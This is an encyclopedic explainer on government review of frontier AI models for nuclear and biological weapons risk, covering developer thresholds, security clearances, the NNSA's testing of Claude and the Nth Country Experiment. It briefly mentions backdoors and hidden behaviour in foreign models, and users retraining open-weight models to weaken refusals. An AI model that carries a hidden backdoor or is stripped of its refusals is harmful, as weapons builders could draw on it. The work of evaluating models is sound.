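# Security-cleared government review of AI models for nuclear and biological weapons risk

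## Weapons-risk thresholds, classified knowledge and the people cleared to see it

Large AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, can explain technical subjects, plan experiments and work out why a procedure failed. These abilities help students and engineers, but they could also help someone build a weapon. Since 2023, the leading developers have published rules for testing new models for that danger. Some models also undergo a *cleared review*, in which government officials with security clearances test the model and judge its answers against classified knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons. In the best-documented case, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has been testing models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, since 2024. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation.

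Developers bring in cleared reviewers because they cannot get some of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. That judgment requires knowing what weapon builders need, where they tend to fail, and whether a given answer would get them past the failure. Much of this knowledge is secret for nuclear weapons, so an engineer at an AI company who reads a fluent answer to a weapons question may have no lawful way to find out whether it is right. Anthropic gave much the same reason for going to the NNSA, saying that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone.

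### How a developer reaches a determination

A *threshold* is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework or a government rule requires stronger safeguards. A *determination* is a developer's or government's stated conclusion about whether a model crosses a weapons-risk threshold. The developer sets its thresholds in advance in the framework, a standing policy document. The determination for a model usually appears in its *system card*, the report the developer publishes with the model on its tests and safety conclusions. Readers need the framework to understand what that determination means.

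A published determination can be very short. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its safety policy's change log: "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold" (Anthropic, 2026). That threshold concerned automated AI research, not weapons, but a weapons determination can take the same form. The company added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments more subjective than it would like.

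OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its process in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff first run automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that they can measure what it is able to do. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which is read by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive". This may include laboratory studies, outside evaluators or *red teaming*, in which experts act as hostile users to find out what harmful help a system gives. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In a later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company extended safety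 reviews to every stage from training onwards, but wrote only that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group.

OpenAI says it makes a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so no single test score decides whether a model has reached a threshold. In a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how it meets Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) adds that some tests can help to rule a threshold out, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has reached it. Where OpenAI could not rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, without direct evidence that it had. A system card may therefore report a threshold as crossed only because OpenAI could not rule it out.

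Google takes a similar approach. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" and set alert levels meant to trigger before a model reaches the capability of concern. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and outsiders, including governments, contribute evidence.

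### The chemical and biological thresholds

These thresholds are meant to capture *uplift*, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available means. Uplift depends heavily on the baseline chosen for comparison. For example, a model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Google's is a world without generative AI.

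Anthropic's governing document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, and the company calls its weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

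Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026. The earlier definition centred on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer, more specific definition, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic presents the change as a clarification, but Anthropic wrote in its own log that the update "revises" the threshold so that it better tracks the threat of concern.

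A model that greatly speeds up a competent team but could not replace its best scientist might well have met the old definition and would probably fall short of the new one. Anyone comparing determinations across 2026 therefore has to check which wording applied.

OpenAI sets its thresholds in nearly the same place. A model reaches the *High* level for biology and chemistry if its help would enable a "novice", meaning someone with only basic technical training in the field, to create an existing biological or chemical threat. It reaches the *Critical* level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to an agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches *Critical* if, when connected to laboratory tools, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human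 involvement. The CB-2 wording that ConductAtlas describes does not include this autonomous route.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category, so a determination about that category may rest mostly on biology.

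These levels, defined in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Where nuclear risk stands

None of the three developers has a threshold for nuclear weapons alone. Google includes them in a threshold that also covers other weapons, OpenAI treats them as a research subject but sets no threshold for them, and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 do not cover them.

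| Developer | Lower weapons level | Higher weapons level | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help to people with basic training, known chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: substitute for world-leading specialists, novel chemical or biological weapons | Outside both thresholds |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices, known biological or chemical threats | Critical: novel threats with an expert, or a full biological cycle without humans | Research category, no threshold |
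| Google | Tracked level: material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Critical level: additional expected harm at severe scale | Inside the shared levels, not separate |

In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and when it next described a weapons threshold in its change log, in May 2026, it wrote of "chemical/biological weapons". Anthropic did not explain in the log what happened to the nuclear threshold. Meanwhile, it had told the public that its evaluations with the NNSA were continuing. The company with the best documented nuclear review therefore has no published nuclear threshold that outsiders could compare the results with.

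In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its tracked categories and into a "Research Category", its label for dangers that it wants to study but does not yet measure against thresholds. The company wrote that basic information about weapon design is public, but that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It concluded that "nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified context." OpenAI repeated the argument in its 2026 governance framework, which lists nuclear attack among the risks it must manage, although the two upper tiers of its CBRN scale mention only biological and chemical threats.

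That passage contains two arguments. The first is that fissile material is scarce, which is a reason to think a chatbot adds little to the danger. The second is that weapons knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot tell how much a chatbot adds. Only the second bears on cleared review, because reviewers with access to that knowledge could help assess the danger. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it promises to work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk, and to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the government if a model turns out to be dangerous. For now, it checks how reliably its models refuse high-risk weapons questions, which does not measure what a model could supply if it did not refuse.

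Google names nuclear weapons in its definition of the CBRN domain. Its critical level covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale, and in April 2026 the company added a lower level for significant but less than severe harm. Neither level has a separate nuclear test. A finding that a model is below both levels therefore covers all four kinds of weapon, and when a model reaches one, readers cannot tell from the level alone which kind of weapon was responsible.

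### Clearances and the two routes to secrecy

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Most US agencies use the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in rising order of the damage a leak could do. The Department of Energy, which keeps nuclear weapons data, has its own clearances. The *Q* clearance requires an investigation comparable to that for Top Secret and permits access to nuclear weapons information up to the highest level. The *L* clearance is closer to an ordinary Secret clearance, but it permits access to the most closely held category of nuclear information only up to the Confidential level. Much weapon-design information is classified above that level, so an L holder could not use it to check a model's answers.

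A Q clearance alone does not give access to every file. The holder must also have a *need-to-know*, meaning that whoever controls the information agrees that the holder requires it for a particular official task. The Energy Department also requires separate approval for some categories of its weapons data. One of these, Sigma 20, covers improvised nuclear devices, which a terrorist group might try to build. A Q-cleared physicist could therefore join a review of an AI model without access to the data most relevant to nuclear terrorism.

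Information becomes secret in the United States by two legal routes. The older is the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category called *Restricted Data*. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it as such. In the government's view, that holds even for a private person who works it out without seeing any official secret, though the legal limits of this claim are disputed. If the government is right, an AI model's correct answer to a weapons-design question could itself be Restricted Data, in which case an uncleared tester who saved it would have a legal problem.

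*National security information*, by contrast, becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows an authorized official to classify information that the government owns, produced or controls if it falls under a listed subject and the official can describe the damage that disclosure would do. The listed subjects include weapons of mass destruction. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

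Most biology falls under neither. Congress has never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for pathogens, so no biological information is classified automatically. Universities, hospitals and companies produce and publish most of the knowledge, and officials cannot classify what the government neither owns nor controls. A directive that President Reagan issued in 1985 keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Federal rules restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, but they apply to samples and laboratories, not to published research on those organisms. Most classified biology comes from the government's own work: intelligence on foreign weapons programmes, some records of the offensive programme that the United States gave up in 1969, and certain studies of threats and weak points in biodefence.

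A developer can therefore hire virologists who know most of what there is to know about a pathogen and are allowed to discuss it with the company's staff. It can also hire nuclear physicists, but the ones who know how weapons work are not allowed to tell their employer.

### Who does the assessing

Four kinds of assessor take part in this work, and they differ in their access to the model and in what they are allowed to know about weapons.

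The developer's own staff have the most access to the model. They can test versions the public never gets, at the highest settings and over many months of training. A few may have held clearances in earlier jobs, but that doesn't entitle them to consult classified files for the company. They also have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to release the model.

A *commercial evaluator* is a private or non-profit body that tests models for developers, normally with unclassified material only. It can compare models from several companies and hire specialists that no single developer employs, which is enough to assess much of the biological risk. On nuclear questions, it can establish whether a model repeats or assembles public information, but it has no authoritative source for checking claims that go beyond the public record. Its access also depends on the developer. OpenAI,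 for example, commits to independent testing only where it judges that a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible".

Uncleared government testers work for the state but use the same open material. They include the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have published evaluations based on unclassified tests. These testers do not depend on a developer for their income, and a government may get access that a private firm would not. However, they know no more about weapons than a good commercial evaluator does. The same institute can run both unclassified and classified evaluations, so this category describes the test rather than the institution.

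Cleared government testers, such as those at the NNSA, may compare a model's answer with what the weapons laboratories know. They can recognise when a confident answer is wrong or a dull one is important, while other assessors would have to guess. They may well know less than the developer about how to get the best performance out of a model, so they still need the developer's help. But they may be unable to tell the company's engineers which part of an answer was worrying, because the explanation can be as secret as the weapon data behind it.

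## How a model reaches cleared reviewers

A cleared tester cannot begin without the developer's help, because the company owns the model and decides who may use it. Once the two sides have an agreement, the developer chooses which version to hand over, someone installs it on a computer approved for classified information, and the government finds people with the right clearances who know how to question an AI model. A commercial evaluator also needs the developer's permission but can usually start as soon as the company opens an account for it.

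### The NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic

Published accounts differ by two months on when this work began. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic dated its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. In its August 2025 announcement of a nuclear *classifier* (an automated system that labels conversations as concerning or benign), Anthropic wrote that it had partnered with the agency "last April". This must mean April 2024, because the same post describes a year of NNSA testing before work on the classifier began. Axios also reported in November 2024, in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, that the testing had started that April. In a 2025 article, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Axios described the partnership as running "for over a year", which fits either date.

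The two sides most likely made a formal agreement in February 2024, and testing started in April. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model named in these accounts, in March. This timeline is an inference, because the company has not explained the difference between the two dates and its August post used "partnered" for the later one.

NNSA staff red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a Top Secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, which allowed the NNSA to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own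 tests.

The public could already use both models. Claude 3 Sonnet had been out for about a month when the testing began, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The pilot therefore did not decide whether either model was safe to release. It could still help Anthropic strengthen the safeguards on models in use and teach both Anthropic and the government how to test the next one.

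Less is known about what followed the pilot. In the May 2025 system card, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and that the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. It did not say there whether the NNSA had tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that the evaluations were continuing, again without naming a model. Only Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are named in these accounts as models that the NNSA tested or was due to test.

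In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that only the Pentagon had six months, but Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, described the six months as applying to agencies generally. An NNSA spokesperson told her publication that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

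That statement covers more than safety testing. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), and scientists there could use it as an ordinary work tool. The order could have stopped both ordinary use and safety testing, since testers also have to run the model.

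This coverage does not show whether NNSA staff tested a Claude model in 2026 or how the department's review ended. Anthropic's assurance that evaluations were continuing came six months before the order, so it does not show what happened afterward. Two later events suggest that cleared testing may have continued. In late March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the government from enforcing the order, and by May another part of the government had renegotiated its own testing agreement with Anthropic.

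### Agreements with the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's testing centre negotiates with developers on behalf of the government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement allowing the institute to test their models for national security risks before release.

Two months later, President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run safety tests in classified settings. For nuclear weapons, the memorandum directed the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to develop the ability to test models quickly, using Restricted Data where necessary, and to find secure ways of moving companies' models into its facilities. For chemical and biological weapons, it directed agencies to first draw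 up a roadmap for classified evaluations, and the Energy Department to set up a pilot project. The difference between the two sets of tasks matches practice at the time, since the NNSA had already been testing Claude for about six months.

It is unclear whether the memorandum still has legal force. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not by itself cancel the memorandum. The agreements with developers now have a different basis. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announces the newest agreements, cites Trump's AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary, and does not mention the memorandum.

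On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identified as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not been released to the public.

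The agreements "support testing in classified environments" and allow evaluators from across the government to take part. A company could therefore agree on access with Commerce and then have weapons specialists from the Energy Department test its model. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified or whether any concerned nuclear weapons, so outsiders cannot tell from the total how often such testing happens.

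The centre has since changed its name again. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described it as "recently renamed", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. On that page, NIST gives the centre the job of leading "unclassified evaluations", with a focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but does not list nuclear weapons among the examples. The centre also coordinates with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, and the classified testing presumably takes place through them.

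In a recent unclassified project, CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models, produced 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful applications. The government chose the subject, and the company supplied the experts and ran about 30 models through the test, FedScoop reported. A commercial evaluator can work at that scale because its staff don't need clearances and the models don't have to move into a secure facility.

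Developers take part in the arrangement voluntarily, and in May 2026 the centre still had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Members of Congress had drafted bills to provide one, but none had passed. The centre had also lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

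In the same week, the administration was reported to be considering an executive order to make review before release mandatory. But by August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A developer can still decline to show its model to nuclear weapons specialists.

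### Which version the testers receive

Testing the public version of a model shows what a hostile user could get from it despite its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also test versions with the safeguards against harmful answers removed, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". These tests come closer to showing what the model can do, which is what a weapons threshold concerns.

According to NIST, developers "frequently" give the Commerce Department's centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, but the agency did not say which companies do so. Neither Anthropic nor Axios said which version of Claude the testers had in the NNSA pilot. This omission matters because, if they had the public version, a reassuring result would have partly reflected Anthropic's safeguards in 2024 and been weaker evidence about the underlying model.

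The model can also change between the test and the release. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and testers who want to finish before launch have to use an early one. In 2025, for example, Anthropic ran its own unclassified biology trial of how much Claude Sonnet 4 helped novices, using an earlier snapshot that it thought was probably less capable than the final model. It did not expect the difference to change its conclusion.

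Testers may not see a model's full capability even without its safeguards. On one virology test in the same system card, Anthropic found that the finished models, with their safeguards, scored higher than the helpful-only versions. The most cautious approach would be to test both, and to test the final version again if it differs from the snapshot.

A commercial evaluator can repeat a test much more easily than cleared testers can. Once the developer releases a new version of a model, the evaluator can rerun its questions through the public service the same day and look for differences. Cleared testers can do that too with questions that contain no secrets, but to repeat a classified test they need the new version inside a classified system.

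The model's tools also differ. Anthropic gives its models web search in its own knowledge tests, and many ordinary users have it too. Computers approved for highly classified work generally have no connection to the public internet, so a model running on one would have no live search unless someone built a substitute. A review might then underestimate what a user could get from the model with web search.

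### Where the testing takes place

Security officials have to *accredit* a computer system, or approve it for information up to a stated classification level, before staff may put secrets into it. Someone then has to copy the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, onto that system. This is slow and expensive, but it lets cleared reviewers do what no commercial evaluator can. They can put classified facts into a question to see whether the model can build on them, and they can lawfully keep an answer that turns out to contain secrets.

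Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios. AWS runs separate clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. In January 2025, it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally available in the Top Secret cloud through Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. According to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025), Bedrock neither keeps customers' content nor shares it with the models' developers.

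A reviewer handling weapons data needs that protection because the developer would otherwise receive every question. But it also prevents Anthropic's engineers from watching the session. If a tester words questions badly, or leaves on a setting that makes the model perform worse, nobody who knows the model well is there to notice. Developers can give advice beforehand or send staff who hold clearances.

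The same launch gives a rough idea of how long accreditation takes. An executive quoted in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* referred to the "upgraded" version, which Anthropic released in October 2024, so the delay for that version was under three months. The original version had come out in June, seven months before the launch. The NNSA may have had earlier access through a special arrangement, since its pilot already included testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, before the general launch.

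Even a short delay matters when developers release new models every few months. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the month the pilot was due to end. At an AWS event in the summer of 2026, Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said more generally that the government could no longer set the pace in technology or live with purchasing cycles of five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

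Williams was speaking as the agency announced its own new cloud, also built with AWS, for information that is both Secret and Restricted Data. NNSA launched it on June 30, 2026, as the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such information, meaning an approval that covers the whole agency (NNSA, 2026). The authorization matters because Restricted Data has its own rules, and a cloud approved for Top Secret intelligence is not automatically approved for weapon designs.

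It is therefore unclear how freely the 2024 testers could put Restricted Data into Claude. They may have had a narrower approval for their own system. They may also have asked questions without weapons data and compared the answers with what they knew. Even then, an answer that was correct and sensitive enough could still have created Restricted Data on the machine. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has explained how they dealt with this.

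The new cloud could make such tests easier, but neither the announcement nor the coverage shows that the NNSA uses it to test outside models. Its first workloads are for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in scientific research. MeriTalk reported that the cloud would connect the NNSA's laboratories, plants and production sites for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It handles data classified only up to Secret, so a review that needed Top Secret weapons data would have to take place elsewhere.

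OpenAI took a different route, announcing in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models, o1 or a closely related model, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, would use it for work that included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

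The laboratories were to use OpenAI's model as a research tool, not to test whether it could help someone build a bomb. A physicist who asks for help with a simulation may notice that the model's answers reveal too much about weapons, but nobody has asked the physicist to look for or measure this. The project does show that a developer and a weapons laboratory can agree to run a leading model on the laboratory's own hardware. They could use the same arrangement for a safety review if both wanted one.

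### Who does the testing

Anthropic describes the people who tested Claude only as NNSA staff. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the project in 2024, led the agency's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation. That part of the agency is well suited to the project because its specialists study how a terrorist group or a hostile state might try to get a weapon, and reviewing an AI model requires that knowledge as much as weapon physics.

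The government has a broader pool of reviewers in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with the Commerce Department's centre as chair. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. They were to develop new tests and carry out joint red teaming and risk assessments in fields including nuclear, biological and chemical security. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

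The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten national laboratories that joined. They include all three weapons laboratories and others better known for open science, such as Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley. Membership alone does not show that a laboratory has tested anything. In its 2026 announcement, NIST says the taskforce regularly gives feedback, which could mean anything from running a classified test to commenting on a draft.

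None of these announcements gives the number of people cleared to test models, but the pool is probably small. A nuclear reviewer needs the right clearance and approvals, deep knowledge of weapon design, and skill at drawing out an AI model's best performance. People with that knowledge presumably have other duties, such as maintaining the stockpile. A commercial evaluator that runs short of biologists can hire more within weeks, but a new government physicist may wait months for a clearance and then need years to learn weapon design.

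OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories partly addresses the shortage. The company said its researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used its models and advise the laboratories on AI safety. These researchers could show government testers how to get the best results from a model, and the testers could tell them what went wrong in more detail than they could tell an uncleared colleague. But the researchers could not repeat the classified parts to the rest of the company, and outsiders would have reason to question a review that relied heavily on the developer's own employees.

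Testers other than government departments also want access. In May 2026, Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI similar to its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Each new partner adds expertise but also needs time and staff from the developer, and early access to its models, in the same busy weeks before a launch.

### Models that anyone can download

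Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these *open-weight* models. A government can therefore run any tests it likes on them without an account or any agreement with the developer. The Commerce Department's centre has assessed at least one such model from abroad, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. NIST does not say on the centre's page whether cleared staff tested it against classified weapons knowledge.

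Open-weight models are in some ways the easiest to bring into a classified review. Testers download the same weights that the public has, so they don't risk testing an early snapshot that differs from the released model. Once the files are inside an accredited system, no company can see what the testers do. Foreign models need some care, since the centre's duties include looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in them, and a weapons laboratory would want that done before giving the model access to its data.

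Unless the developer shares the weights early, reviewers get them at the same time as everyone else, and copies may be all over the world by the time the reviewers reach a conclusion. If they find that a model gives dangerous nuclear help, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one. Testing the published version is also not enough, because users can retrain the model to weaken its refusals or improve its skills. A useful review would have to estimate what a capable user could turn the model into.

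Agreements do not yet close this gap. Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, was not among the five companies with agreements in May 2026, and Chinese developers have little reason to send unreleased models to the US government. Cleared reviewers can warn officials about a danger in models like these, but the developers have not promised to act on the warning.

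## What classified knowledge lets a reviewer check about nuclear risk

A tester asks the model for something a weapon builder would want, and a reviewer judges how much the answer would help. A clearance matters most for that judgment, because the correct information about much of nuclear weapons design is Restricted Data, and a reviewer who doesn't know it can't tell whether the model's answer is right.

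### Marking without an answer key

A tester without a clearance who asks a model a design question may get back a page of reasoning that ends in a number. The tester can check the underlying physics against a textbook and the arithmetic with a calculator, and might find the same number in a reliable public source. Beyond that, the tester has nothing to compare the answer with, and can't tell whether the number is a confident error or a correct inference that reveals a secret.

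A wrong answer about how to build a nuclear weapon would waste a builder's time and money, while a correct one might be a reason to withhold the model. An evaluator who can't tell them apart must either treat every fluent answer as dangerous, which raises false alarms, or assume that models make things up in this field and fail to notice when one starts giving correct answers.

An uncleared tester can't solve the problem of checking a model's answer by gathering more opinions. A physicist who knows the correct answer isn't allowed to confirm it to someone without clearance, and a second model was probably trained on similar public material and may make the same mistakes.

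Uncleared evaluators therefore use *proxies*, questions that have public answers and should get easier for a model as its dangerous abilities grow. Reactor physics is an obvious subject. A poor score is fairly reassuring, because a model that fails undergraduate nuclear physics is unlikely to design a bomb. A good score shows only that the model knows the basics, and more models get good scores as they improve.

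Outside experts can improve the proxies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, runs an *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that draws on researchers in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament, and releases material only after specialists have reviewed it. These experts know a lot about how past weapons programmes succeeded or failed, but without a clearance they can't check a model's answers against classified information either.

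Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke for the project with Anthropic, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation." She is largely right, because the government legally controls access to most of the information needed for it.

### What a cleared reviewer can check

The most basic check is whether a model's answer is correct. A weapons laboratory has the results of real nuclear tests and the simulation programs, called *codes*, that its staff have compared with those results. If no file contains the answer, the reviewer may be able to calculate it with these codes. Reviewers can also give partial marks by distinguishing a mistake that would ruin a design from one that a competent builder would notice and fix within a week.

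Cleared reviewers can judge how close an answer comes to classified facts, separately from whether it is correct. A correct answer may be harmless because the government declassified the information decades ago. If the model chose the right method and made a mistake only in the last step, its answer may still be worrying. A cleared reviewer can recognise this and warn that a slightly better model might get it right, whereas an uncleared tester can't tell which of two wrong answers is closer.

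Combinations of answers are harder to judge. A model might give ten answers that each repeat public information but together reveal a secret. This matters especially for chatbots, because gathering and organizing scattered material is one of the things they do best. An evaluator who checks the answers one at a time will find each of them in a public source and may approve them all. To recognize the danger, the evaluator has to know the secret already.

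The remaining check, and the one most directly relevant to uplift, is which steps actually hold a weapons programme back. A builder gains very little from even an excellent explanation of an easy step, but could save a year with an unremarkable comment about a manufacturing fault. Historians have published a lot about where earlier programmes got stuck, and governments also hold intelligence on more recent ones and their own laboratories' records of what went wrong. This check depends more on judgement than the others do, and cleared experts may disagree. A career weapon designer, for example, may overrate the importance of design.

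No single reviewer has all the classified information needed to check a model's answers, because need-to-know rules and separate approvals for categories such as Sigma 20 limit what each person can see. A thorough review therefore probably needs several people, each able to check a different part.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials faced a version of this marking problem in 1964, when the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, set out to discover whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Analysts had begun to speak of the "Nth country" after France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, because nobody knew how many more would follow, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a George Washington University group that publishes declassified documents.

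Livermore chose two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and a third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965. None had any weapon design experience. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), edited by James Frank, a veteran weapon designer at the laboratory, sets out the rules. The three could use any unclassified source, and their goal was to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations." They were to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so they did not have to work out how to manufacture the parts.

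The three physicists could also ask for calculations and for the results of imagined experiments, which Livermore staff supplied using only open techniques. They were forbidden to see any secrets, but they held Q clearances because whatever they designed would itself be Restricted Data. The laboratory kept them apart from its weapon designers and made them put every technical question in writing, to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*).

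The physicists chose the harder of the two known kinds of fission bomb, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. The work took about three person-years over two and a half years, and they finished their report in December 1966. In April 1967 the laboratory ran a hypothetical test of the bomb.

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, then checked the design much as a cleared reviewer would check a model's answer. They ran it through codes that the three designers had never been allowed to use, and the results disagreed with some of the designers' figures. The legible parts of their critique, which Frank included in his report, deal largely with the size of the explosion. Eby and Germain concluded that confidence in the predicted size was unwarranted. The designers could not have discovered this themselves, even though they had worked carefully from the best open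 sources.

Yet the laboratory considered the experiment a success. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, they learned this only after their final briefing at Livermore. But according to the 1969 report, the laboratory gave them the test results in April 1967, at about the time of a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club", so Dobson may have misremembered the timing.

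The Nuclear Museum is more doubtful. It describes the results as unknown and cites the Eby and Germain critique as a sign that some experts did not share the designers' confidence. The critique does count against the designers' numbers, but it is weak evidence that the bomb would have failed, because Dobson and colleagues recorded in 1969 that the experiment's success was an unclassified fact. Almost any further detail was secret. Even their briefing, which came entirely from public sources, was legally Secret.

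The Energy Department released part of the 1967 report in 1995, after the National Security Archive filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The archive published a heavily redacted version of the 1969 report in January 2025. Readers can now learn the rules, the designers' backgrounds, the general type of bomb and rough costs. The department removed the main conclusions, most of the design and the list of publicly available works that the physicists used.

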